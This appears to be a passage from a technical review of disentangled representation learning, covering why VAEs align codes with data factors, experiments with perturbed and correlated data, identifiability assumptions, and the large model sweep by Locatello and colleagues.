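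Exact ties are probably rare in richer data, but two solutions can be close enough for the seed to matter, which would help to explain the wide variation between seeds in the large sweep by Locatello and colleagues. Zietlow and colleagues examined β-VAEs trained on 3D Shapes with different seeds. The disentangled runs encoded wall colour and orientation in separate coordinates. The entangled runs all mixed the two factors in much the same way. In a plot of the two coordinates, colour changed with the angle around the centre and orientation with the distance from it. The seed seems to have determined which of a few competing solutions a run reached. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) bases a label-free selection rule on the PCA-like bias.

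### Small changes to the pictures

If VAEs succeed because the factors happen to match the local principal components, changing the local variation should make them fail even if the factors stay the same. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes.

They trained β-VAEs from several restarts and kept the run with the highest MIG, which gave the disentangled code, and the run with the lowest, which gave the entangled code. Both codes were good enough to rebuild the pictures. They then froze both encoders, kept feeding them the original pictures, and trained three other networks together. Two were decoders, one for each code, that learned to produce altered pictures. The third took the true factor values of a picture and output a faint pattern to add to it. Its training rewarded patterns that made the altered picture easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild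 from the disentangled one. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 3D Shapes, they got better results with four models of each kind instead of one.

The pattern depends only on the factor values, so each altered picture keeps the same factors and nothing else varies. Zietlow and colleagues then trained new models on the altered pictures, with ten seeds per method and as many coordinates as factors. As a control, they added random noise with the same maximum size to the original pictures.

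Two of the compared methods also learn from the order of pictures in time. SlowVAE is a VAE that assumes few factors change from one picture to the next. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE, trains a classifier on ordered pictures. The table gives the average MIG.

| Method | dSprites: original | altered | random noise | 3D Shapes: original | altered | random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
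| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's score fell from 0.60 to 0.09 when the pictures were altered, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder on the original pictures. It scored 0.66 under random noise, so faint disturbances alone do no harm. PCL's score rose from 0.44 to 0.47, so a learner could still find the factors in the altered pictures. PCL had the advantage of time order, but SlowVAE had the same advantage and its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13.

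The results on dSprites are less clear. Random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites pictures differ so little that noise hides the weaker factors, such as rotation. The size of the effect also depends on the metric. On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's DCI Disentanglement score fell from 0.73 to 0.43 with the designed patterns, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.56.

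Retuning the regularisation strength did not restore the VAEs' performance. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of it, but only when it began to deactivate coordinates the models needed. A model with fewer active coordinates than factors cannot give each factor its own coordinate.

This is strong evidence that the β-VAE's success on 3D Shapes depends on its bias matching the images. It does not show how often ordinary data would lack such a match, because Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design the patterns to make VAEs fail.

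### Changing the reconstruction loss

How well the code matches the factors also depends on how the loss measures the difference between two pictures. In Michlo and colleagues' account, when noise makes the codes of two pictures overlap, the decoder sometimes produces the wrong one. This mistake adds less to the loss if the two pictures have similar pixels, so training moves similar pictures close together in the code. If pixel differences grow steadily as pictures get further apart along each factor, the resulting layout can resemble the factors.

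The XYSquares data set is designed so that a pixel-by-pixel loss can't help a variational autoencoder learn which positions are close together. Each picture is 64 pixels square and shows a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square can occupy 8 horizontal and 8 vertical positions, which gives six factors and 8⁶ = 262,144 pictures. The squares move in steps of their own width, so a square's old and new positions never overlap, and a move of one step changes exactly as many pixels as a move of seven.

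The β-VAE did much worse on XYSquares than on the usual data sets, even at its best hyperparameters. So did Ada-GVAE, a method that receives extra information from pairs of pictures. The scores improved when Michlo and colleagues moved the grid positions close enough together for neighbouring positions to overlap. They then went back to the original pictures and added to the loss a second reconstruction error, computed on heavily blurred copies. After blurring, even squares on opposite sides of the picture overlap a little, and nearby squares overlap more. Disentanglement improved greatly for both methods, though the data and the factors were unchanged.

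Michlo and colleagues conclude that the field's focus on regularisation is misplaced and that disentanglement in VAEs is largely an accident of the reconstruction loss and the data. The claim about the loss and the data fits the other evidence well. Calling the focus on regularisation misplaced goes too far, because in Rolínek and colleagues' comparison on dSprites, the model with a full covariance matrix lost its alignment even though it had the same images and the same kind of reconstruction loss.

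### Correlated factors

The factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes are independent, but in most real collections they are not. For example, taller people tend to have longer feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example, then varies the correlations in the data set without changing the images themselves.

A VAE's prior treats the coordinates as independent. A model with one coordinate for height and another for foot length would therefore generate tall people with tiny feet too often to match the data. Träuble and colleagues proved that if the true factors are dependent and the prior is factorised, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its code is entangled. The likelihood, which does not distinguish between entangled and disentangled codes when the factors are independent, therefore favours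 entangled codes when they are dependent.

To see how much this matters in training, they sampled pictures so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, tended to rise together, with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2s²)

Here α puts the two factors on the same scale, and a smaller s means a stronger correlation. The study used values of s from 0.2 to 0.7 of the factors' range, plus an uncorrelated version. It covered the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six settings per method and five seeds per setting, for 180 models per data set and correlation strength and 2,880 in all. Another 1,380 models were trained on pairs of pictures.

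Träuble and colleagues measured how strongly a pair of factors shares coordinates. They trained a model to predict each factor from the code and linked each factor to the coordinates that mattered for predicting it. They then raised the threshold for a link until the two factors were no longer in the same connected group. The score is the threshold at which this happened, so a higher score means more entanglement. The table gives the average scores for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

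| Correlated pair | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and orientation | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small, but in the same direction, on dSprites and MPI3D. One reason may be that models separate the factors of those two data sets less well to begin with, so a correlation has less separation to reduce.

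The way the models mixed the factors also fits the PCA account. When size and orientation were strongly correlated in 3D Shapes, one coordinate typically followed the line along which both increase, and another covered the small deviations perpendicular to it. PCA would choose the same two directions for two correlated measurements.

Even labels did not guarantee a good choice among these models. Of the 180 trained on 3D Shapes with s = 0.2, the one with the highest DCI Disentanglement still mixed size and orientation in two coordinates. Its score was high because it separated the other factors well and the score is averaged over the whole code. The model had still learned more than the correlation, since it could reconstruct images of large objects at orientations that never occurred with large objects in training. The codes of these images extended the grid formed by the training images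 in a regular way.

A little extra information undid much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the two factors, and the pair's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Models trained on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor often separated the correlated factors perfectly. The study covers only simple correlations between two factors at a time, in pictures with few factors, so it does not show what happens when many factors depend on one another in complicated ways.

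### Natural images

Zietlow and colleagues left open whether real data have local structure that VAEs can rely on. This is hard to test without knowing the true factors.

Colour offers a partial test, since researchers know its statistics well. Across natural images, the main uncorrelated directions of colour variation are brightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, so these three should appear in the codes of VAEs if VAEs follow principal components. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, looked for them in the VAEs inside five text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. These VAEs encode a picture as a grid with between 4 and 32 channels. Adding a constant to one channel across the whole grid and decoding the result shifted the picture's colours in a consistent direction. A linear approximation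 of each encoder also responded most strongly to patterns of brightness and opposing colours.

A single channel usually shifted the picture along a mixture of colour directions, and several channels could have similar effects. Small changes to a channel affected only colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. Each channel matched one of the three expected directions only in models that Santamaria and colleagues trained with three channels.

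This supports the idea that the statistics of the data shape the code, but it is weaker evidence about the role of the noise. Ordinary autoencoders with three channels, which have no noise, found the same axes, and Rolínek and colleagues' theory does not explain why. The VAEs in text-to-image systems also have very little regularisation, with β around one millionth, and they train with additional losses that measure how realistic the picture looks.

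These axes also may not be the factors a person would name. For example, the brightness of a photograph depends on both the lighting and the colours of the objects in it, so a coordinate that follows brightness perfectly still mixes two causes.

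## Inductive biases chosen on purpose

The β-VAE's preference for local principal components is a side effect of its noise model, and it suits some data sets better than others. Researchers can instead choose a preference deliberately by stating an assumption about how the pictures arose, working out its consequences, and building a model that satisfies it. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists the options as restricting the possible decoders, the possible priors, or both.

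### Two kinds of identifiability

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two guarantees that such an assumption might provide. A method has statistical identifiability if all runs that reach the minimum of the loss learn the same representation, and structural identifiability if all of them recover the true factors. Both definitions allow a simple transformation h, such as a reordering of the coordinates, and a small error ε:

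statistical: ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε for the encoders f and f′ of any two such runs

structural: ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε, where u gives the true factors of each picture

Two encoders that both match the truth also match each other, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The learner that always settles on horizontal and vertical axes shows that the reverse does not hold. Researchers can measure agreement between runs without labels by training twice and comparing the results, but measuring agreement with the truth requires either the true factors or an assumption about them.

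### Orthogonal influences

Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues introduced in the paper discussed earlier, assumes the orthogonality that VAEs produce by accident. Their motivating example is the party with several microphones. The speakers did not choose their places to suit one another, so their effects on the recordings should not be coordinated. In geometric terms, the change that one source causes in the recordings should be at right angles to the change from any other source. They note that random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular anyway.

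Their contrast measures how far a mixing function f departs from this:

contrast = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|

J is the Jacobian of f, and ∂f/∂sᵢ is its column for source i. The second term is the log of the volume that the columns span. As with the parallelogram earlier, the contrast is zero only if the columns are orthogonal. For the linear decoder with singular values 3 and 1, the contrast is log 3 − log 3 = 0 when the code is aligned and log 5 − log 3, or about 0.51, after a 45-degree rotation. The contrast does not depend on the sources' order, or on their units, since doubling the scale of a source adds log 2 to both terms. For a nonlinear mixture, one averages the contrast over the sources' distribution.

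Gresele and colleagues proved that the contrast is positive for every solution from Darmois's construction if at least two of the recordings depend on each other. If the true mixing preserves angles, the contrast also rules out the rotation trick behind the 2019 theorem, except for rotations that only exchange the non-Gaussian sources. In simulations with 1,000 random two-source mixtures, every learned Darmois solution had a contrast clearly above zero. They then trained models on mixtures of five and seven sources, with 50 models at each of three penalty weights (0, 0.5 and 1). Most models fitted the data well at every weight, but those with a penalty recovered the sources better, with similar results at 0.5 and 1.

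Gresele and colleagues did not claim full identifiability, and the white dot shows how it can fail. Horizontal and vertical steps are perpendicular, and so are steps along the two diagonals, so both pairs have a contrast of zero. Polar coordinates also have a contrast of zero, because a step away from the centre is perpendicular to a step around it. In a round normal cloud, the distance and the angle are also independent.

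*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves identifiability under stronger conditions. The function that maps factors to images must have a Jacobian with orthogonal columns, and it must stay smooth and non-degenerate up to the edges of the factors' ranges. Polar coordinates are degenerate at distance zero, where every angle gives the same point. Any interaction between factors must also be visible when they vary one at a time. Finally, the factors must either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or be free to occur in every combination within a bounded range. In both cases, only the factors' order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one remain unknown.

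The second option, which allows correlated factors, can be illustrated with a dot on a square field. The dot can have any horizontal position together with any vertical position. But a dot at the far end of one diagonal must be at the middle of the other, so the diagonal coordinates do not occur in every combination. The proof generalises this by showing that if two models fit the same data and the factors of each fill a cube, the map between the cubes must send faces to faces. On each face, orthogonality then matches one factor of the first model to one factor of the second, and the smoothness conditions extend this match to the interior.

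The paper's experiments used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that convert each data point into a code and back, so the exact likelihood can be computed. The 720 flows differed in the number of factors (three, six or nine), whether the factors were independent, which of two kinds of mixing was used, and whether Gresele and colleagues' penalty was applied. Flows without the penalty fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Flows with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

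The paper presents its result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which covers arbitrary generative models. The simulated data were built to satisfy the paper's assumptions, so the experiments show that the penalty works when those assumptions hold, but do not test whether they hold for photographs.

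### Ordered features in photographs

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, applied the same penalty to photographs of celebrities. Their entropy-ordered flows minimise

−log likelihood + λ × contrast

The code for a 28 × 28 pixel picture in three colours has 2,352 coordinates, so computing every column of the Jacobian for every picture would be slow. Galperin and Köthe compute one random column per picture and scale up the result. A training step then takes about 2.5 times as long as it does for an ordinary flow.

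After training, Galperin and Köthe sort the coordinates by an entropy that equals, up to a constant, the average of log ‖Jᵢ‖, where Jᵢ is column i of the decoder's Jacobian. Coordinates that change the picture a lot come first, and those that carry only noise come last. Sorting fixes the order of the coordinates and the normal prior fixes their scale, so only their signs remain arbitrary. They proved that the optimum for linear decoders is principal component analysis. For nonlinear decoders they rely on experiments, and they aim only for statistical identifiability because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph.

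To compare two runs, they looked at how each coordinate changes the same training pictures and paired the coordinates that matched best. A coordinate counted as stable if the average squared cosine between the two directions of change was at least 0.5. At λ = 1, two runs shared about 121 stable coordinates after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and 154 after 500. VAE variants that Galperin and Köthe had tuned for stability had at most 16, and ordinary flows had none. They also shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way and retrained. The features were the same once the pixels were put back, so they do not depend on the network having built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

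Choosing λ by stability on the face photographs would not have given the coordinates that best matched human labels. Held-out likelihood and stability, neither of which requires labels, both peaked at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, only 25 coordinates were stable, but a disentanglement score based on labelled attributes of the faces was higher, at 1.00 instead of 0.72. PCA had 653 stable components and scored 0.52. On dSprites, where the true factors are known, λ = 0.1 also did better, with an average MIG of 0.26 compared with 0.14 at λ = 1.

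### Assumptions about the prior

Restricting the decoder can still leave a rotation undetermined. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies decoders for binary data that apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the factors. When the model learns its prior freely, the decoder is determined only up to a rotation as the number of observed variables grows. Something else, such as a less flexible prior, has to determine the rotation.

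A standard normal prior can't distinguish the coordinate axes from rotated ones, because rotation leaves it unchanged. A mixture prior might, if each coordinate of the code clusters around a few values, as the shape factor in dSprites would. The codes then form a grid of clusters, and rotating the grid by 45 degrees changes its distribution. The prior is still not enough, because the 2019 theorem also covers clustered factors. The map that entangles such factors has to be nonlinear, so a guarantee also requires limits on how nonlinear the decoder can be.

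In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Patil et al. (2026) use a hierarchical mixture prior of this general kind in a model they prove identifiable. "Nonparametric" means that the number of clusters is not fixed in advance, so the prior can grow to represent the variation in the data. On 3D Shapes and MPI3D, the model consistently outperformed strong baselines. It has no added regularisation term and, according to Patil et al., does not need careful tuning. This would remove one of the hardest choices to make without labels, though the evidence comes from two benchmarks with known factors.

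### Biases in the architecture

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, restrict the values that codes can take. Their quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE) has twice as many coordinates as the data have factors, and each coordinate can take only ten learned values. The encoder outputs a number for each coordinate, and the model replaces it with the nearest allowed value. For the six factors of 3D Shapes, 12 × 10 = 120 learned numbers define 10¹² possible codes. Each value appears in 10¹¹ of these codes, which encourages the decoder to give it the same meaning in all of them. Hsu and colleagues also use unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, because they conjecture that the simplest mapping from these codes to the pictures is close to the true one.

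The InfoM score is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor. Averaged over four data sets, QLAE scored 0.76 and a plain autoencoder 0.40. Making all coordinates share one set of allowed values lowered QLAE's score to 0.68, and removing the weight decay lowered it to 0.63.

QLAE has no identifiability theorem, and Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why it works so well. They also worry that they may have fitted the method to the benchmarks, whose factors are discrete too. In 2024, Barin-Pacela and colleagues proved a guarantee for a different kind of quantization, which *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) describes. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of the factors has sharp jumps, whose locations serve as thresholds. Only each factor's position relative to these thresholds is then identifiable, up to the order and direction of the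 axes. But the factors may be correlated, and the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function.

Architecture also affects the result when the loss stays the same. The flow that Galperin and Köthe used contains 12 matrices that can learn to rotate the code's axes. After 100 epochs with all 12 learnable, two runs shared an average of 46.7 stable coordinates. They shared 9.0 when only the last matrix was learnable and 3.3 when none were. The penalty favoured particular axes in all three versions, but training seldom reached them when the network could not easily rotate its code.

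### Independent component analysis after training

Nelson and colleagues leave the axes alone during training and fix them afterwards. Their theory assumes that the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that it stretches or shrinks small steps by a factor of at most 1 + L. It also assumes that all ideal runs produce the same outputs. If two decoders preserve distances exactly and produce the same pictures, the distances between codes must be the same in both runs, and the codes can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. When L is above zero, the remaining error is at most proportional to

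√(2L + L²)

This grows quickly at first. It is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1.

Nelson and colleagues then whiten the codes, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, and use independent component analysis (ICA) to remove the rotation. Only the order and signs of the coordinates remain unknown. They tested this on pairs of existing models from different training runs and compared ICA with the best possible rotation, which they could compute because they had both models' codes for the same inputs. ICA achieved nearly 60% of the best rotation's reduction in error for masked autoencoders (models that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image), 40% for image classifiers and 25% for a pair of small language models.

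For structural identifiability, the process that made the pictures must also roughly preserve distances, the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the autoencoder must reconstruct perfectly. Pictures of a white square that varies only in position meet the distance condition, because moving the square one step changes the same number of pixels wherever it is. The condition no longer holds when size varies too, because the same step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one.

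Nelson and colleagues followed the test procedure of Hsu and colleagues, so the InfoM scores from the two papers are comparable. Falcor3D and Isaac3D contain rendered images of a living room and a kitchen.

| Method | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
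| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

ICA more than doubled the plain autoencoder's score on 3D Shapes but hardly changed it on MPI3D. Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their comparison omits QLAE, which scored higher on average. Both papers used the true factors to choose hyperparameters. Hsu and colleagues tuned one regularisation setting for each method and data set, kept the value that scored best over two seeds, and then trained five more seeds. Nelson and colleagues varied only the weight decay. The table therefore shows how each bias performs with a well-chosen setting, which someone without labels would still have to find.

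Nelson and colleagues also tried the recipe on microscope images of cells, where differences between experimental batches can hide the biology. They trained a classifier to predict from the codes of a large masked autoencoder whether researchers had disrupted a particular gene, and tested it on batches it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original codes, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation of the whitened codes gave 0.679, so the choice of axes made a modest difference.

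### Whether the assumption holds

With a proof of identifiability, choosing the right representation comes down to whether the proof's assumption is true, which can depend on how the factors are defined. Suppose a program draws white squares from a position and a size. If the position is the centre, enlarging the square pushes its left and right edges outwards equally, while moving it to the right adds pixels on one side and removes as many on the other, so the two effects are orthogonal. If the position is the lower left corner, enlarging the square and moving it to the right both add pixels at the right edge, but enlarging it no longer moves the left edge, so the effects are not orthogonal. Both descriptions are sensible, but only the first satisfies the assumption of independent mechanism analysis.

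Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Galperin and Köthe conjecture that flows with orthogonal columns and independent codes cannot represent every distribution. If so, a data set that no such flow fits well must violate the assumption. But a good fit does not confirm the assumption. Suppose a program moves the dot by independent, normally distributed amounts along two axes that meet at 60 degrees. The dot's positions form an elliptical cloud, and a flow with perpendicular axes can fit it perfectly by following its long and short directions. This flow has zero contrast and the best possible likelihood, but neither of its coordinates is a true factor.

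The fit is even less informative when the prior can represent any dependence between factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives the example of a decoder that copies its input. The decoder's columns are orthogonal, and a flexible enough prior can match any data set, with the raw measurements as the "factors". Only the assumption that every combination of factor values is possible excludes such solutions, and that assumption cannot be verified from a finite data set.

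A false assumption can also lead training away from the right answer, as the independent prior did with Träuble and colleagues' correlated factors. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) gives a similar result. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, point out that when new factors do not fit the built-in assumption, somebody has to redesign the loss or the architecture. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, argues that the strong assumptions of ICA theory make it difficult to apply to modern representation learning.

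Even when an assumption is true, the theorems don't guarantee the outcome of a particular training run, because they describe encoders that minimise the loss exactly on unlimited data. Nelson and colleagues leave finite data and imperfect training to later work, and say that their condition on distances is hard to test in a trained network. Galperin and Köthe's flows show how large the gap between theory and training can be. At λ = 10, a very stable solution was available because the flow could have represented PCA, but training did not find it, probably because noise in the estimated penalty overwhelmed the rest of the loss.

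## The 12,000-model sweep and its tests of label-free selection

In the same paper as their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues examined what ordinary training produces. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs and scored each one against the true factors. They then tested whether someone could identify the high-scoring models without knowing those factors.

### The design

The sweep trained each of the six regularised methods at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets: dSprites, its three harder versions, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB. This gives 12,600 models, although Google's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), which announced the study, puts the number at 12,800.

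| Method | What varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| AnnealedVAE | final capacity C | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | weight on the covariances | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

The rest of the setup was the same for every model: a convolutional encoder and decoder, ten coordinates, separate noise for each coordinate, batches of 64 pictures, and 300,000 training steps with the same optimiser. Locatello and colleagues settled this plan in advance and added no settings after seeing results, because extra tuning for some methods would have biased the comparison. Repeating the work would take one Nvidia P100 processor about two and a half years, or roughly an hour and three quarters per model.

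Because the sweep held the rest constant, including architecture, a difference in average score between two methods must come from their losses, and the sweep cannot measure the effect of architecture. All 12,600 models had the diagonal noise that Rolínek and colleagues found to be responsible for aligning a β-VAE's code. The sweep therefore compares penalties added to a shared bias, so similar scores for two methods would not show that inductive biases are unimportant.

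Standardising also meant changing some of the original training settings, such as batch size. Kumar and colleagues had trained the DIP-VAEs with batches of 400, and Chen and colleagues had used 2,048 for β-TCVAE, though their own tests suggested that small batches do little harm. Few official implementations existed, so Locatello and colleagues implemented all the methods and scores from scratch.

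Google Research's open-source library *disentanglement_lib* contains the code for the sweep's methods, scores and data sets. It comes with 10,800 trained models, the number that six of the seven data sets would produce, so later researchers could study the same networks without retraining them.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the study, added the MPI3D dataset, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models. It also added a seventh score and a much closer analysis of why the scores disagree.

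### What the scores depend on

To find out how much the method matters, Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's score from its method alone. The best such prediction is the average score of all models trained with that method. The share of the variance it explains is

1 − Σ (score − group average)² / Σ (score − overall average)²

Averaged over the seven data sets and six scores, the method explained 37% of the variance. This share would be 100% if all models of one method scored the same, and zero if every method had the same average. Grouping the runs by both method and regularization strength, which gives 36 groups of 50 runs per data set, raised the share to 59%. Runs within one of these groups differ only in their seed, so the seed accounts for the remaining 41%.

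The square root of 0.41 is about 0.64, so the standard deviation among runs with identical settings is nearly two thirds of that across all the models. Someone who already knows the best method and strength therefore still faces a lot of variation.

The averages hide large differences between data sets. The table shows the shares for each one, averaged over the six scores.

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
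|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |

Locatello and colleagues conclude that the seed and the regularization strength matter more than the choice of objective. Together they do, but the objective explains 37 percent of the variation in scores, and the strength by itself adds only 22 percentage points. On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the objective explained more than everything else combined. AnnealedVAE did badly on Scream-dSprites, which may account for much of the objective's share there. The strength's share also depends on the values tested, because a wider range would probably have produced a wider range of scores.

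On Cars3D, the FactorVAE scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, as did those of FactorVAE runs at different regularization strengths. A good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good one. This overlap is the most important result for selection, and it holds regardless of how the variation in scores is attributed. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets, but none was consistently better than the others.

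### Why the means stay correlated

Locatello and colleagues checked whether penalties on the noisy codes also make the means uncorrelated, since the means serve as the representation. For each model they encoded 10,000 pictures, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the codes, and computed the total correlation of that distribution. With S as the covariance matrix of the codes, the formula is

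TC = ½ (Σⱼ log Sⱼⱼ − log det S)

The result is zero if the coordinates are uncorrelated, and it grows without limit as one coordinate approaches a linear function of another. A high value is strong evidence that the coordinates are dependent, but they can still be dependent when the value is low, because the formula uses only correlations.

For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but substantially raised the total correlation of the means. The latter also rose for FactorVAE, but less. For DIP-VAE-I it stayed low throughout, as expected from a method that penalises the covariances of the means directly. For DIP-VAE-II it was low on 3D Shapes but not on dSprites.

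A two-coordinate example from Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, shows how the two measurements can come apart. Let the first mean have variance 1 and let the second be exactly one tenth of it, so that its variance is 0.01. The second is a perfect copy of the first, and the total correlation of the means is infinite. Now add noise with variance 0.01 to the first coordinate and noise with variance 1 to the second. Both sampled coordinates have variance 1.01 and their covariance is still 0.1, which gives

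TC = ½ log(1.01² / (1.01² − 0.1²)) ≈ 0.005 nats

Noise in the sampled codes can hide dependence between their means. Cheng and colleagues proved this in general for normally distributed means. If the noise variances stay between two positive limits, the total correlation of the sampled codes has an upper bound that does not depend on the means. A penalty on the sampled codes can therefore be almost fully satisfied even when the means are arbitrarily dependent.

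In that example the second coordinate is nearly passive, meaning that a VAE's decoder would barely use it. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2021) used the released models to show that passive coordinates are the main cause of the gap. Active coordinates have so little noise that their means and samples are about equally disentangled. The means of passive coordinates barely move, but these movements are strongly correlated with the other coordinates, and correlation doesn't depend on their size. Noise hides the movements in the sampled codes. Stronger regularisation makes more coordinates passive, which would explain why it raises the total correlation of the means.

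This makes the finding less alarming. Bonheme and Grzes consider the means a good representation for later tasks and suggest removing the passive coordinates when the next model is sensitive to correlated inputs. Passive coordinates may still affect the scores. Locatello and colleagues leave out coordinates with a variance below 0.05 when they compute the FactorVAE score. Mutual information does not depend on scale, so without a similar filter, a low-variance copy of a useful coordinate could have the second-highest mutual information with a factor and lower the MIG.

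Cheng and colleagues instead penalise the noise variance during training, which keeps the sampled codes close to the means and gives the means a much lower total correlation. The total correlation penalty then does what its designers intended, but this does not help with model selection, because total correlation does not seem to track disentanglement, whether it is measured on the sampled codes or on the means.

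### How far the scores agree

The sweep used six scores to define a good model, and a selection rule can only be as good as the definition it relies on. Locatello and colleagues ranked the models by each score and compared the rankings. On dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, every score except Modularity correlated strongly with the others. On the remaining data sets, the correlations were mild. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were especially closely correlated, as were MIG and DCI Disentanglement.

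Even two closely correlated metrics can rank two good models in opposite orders. The journal version compares a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on 3D Shapes, whose traversals look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE has a much higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI Disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94), so the choice of metric determines which model is selected.

Locatello and colleagues traced such disagreements to two steps in the calculation. Four of the scores (MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI Disentanglement) begin with a table of how strongly each coordinate relates to each factor, then reduce it to one number.

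The reduction determines what the score measures. For each factor, MIG and SAP measure how much a single coordinate stands out from the rest, which is closer to completeness than to disentanglement. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations of two on-off factors, while the other coordinates carry only noise. The MIG would be a perfect 1, because that coordinate determines both factors and the others contain no information about either. DCI Disentanglement would be 0, because the only useful coordinate matters equally for both factors.

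Tables built from mutual information, the importance weights of a tree-based predictor, and the accuracy of a simple linear classifier can also differ in which factors they show as most entangled in the same model. Locatello and colleagues found that MIG agreed better with DCI Disentanglement than with SAP when each score used its own table, but better with SAP when they applied the different reductions to one shared table. They recommend the DCI reduction, ideally on two tables, one from the tree-based predictor and one from mutual information.

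The seed matters much less for the seventh score, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), which measures how far the code moves when one factor is fixed and the others change. In the journal version, method and strength together explain between 82% and 97% of the variance in IRS, depending on the data set. Although the text of that version repeats the averages of 37% and 59%, the figures in its enlarged table average about 43% and 64%, mainly because of the IRS. But the IRS does not correlate well with most of the other scores, so settings that reliably give a high IRS do not ensure a high MIG.

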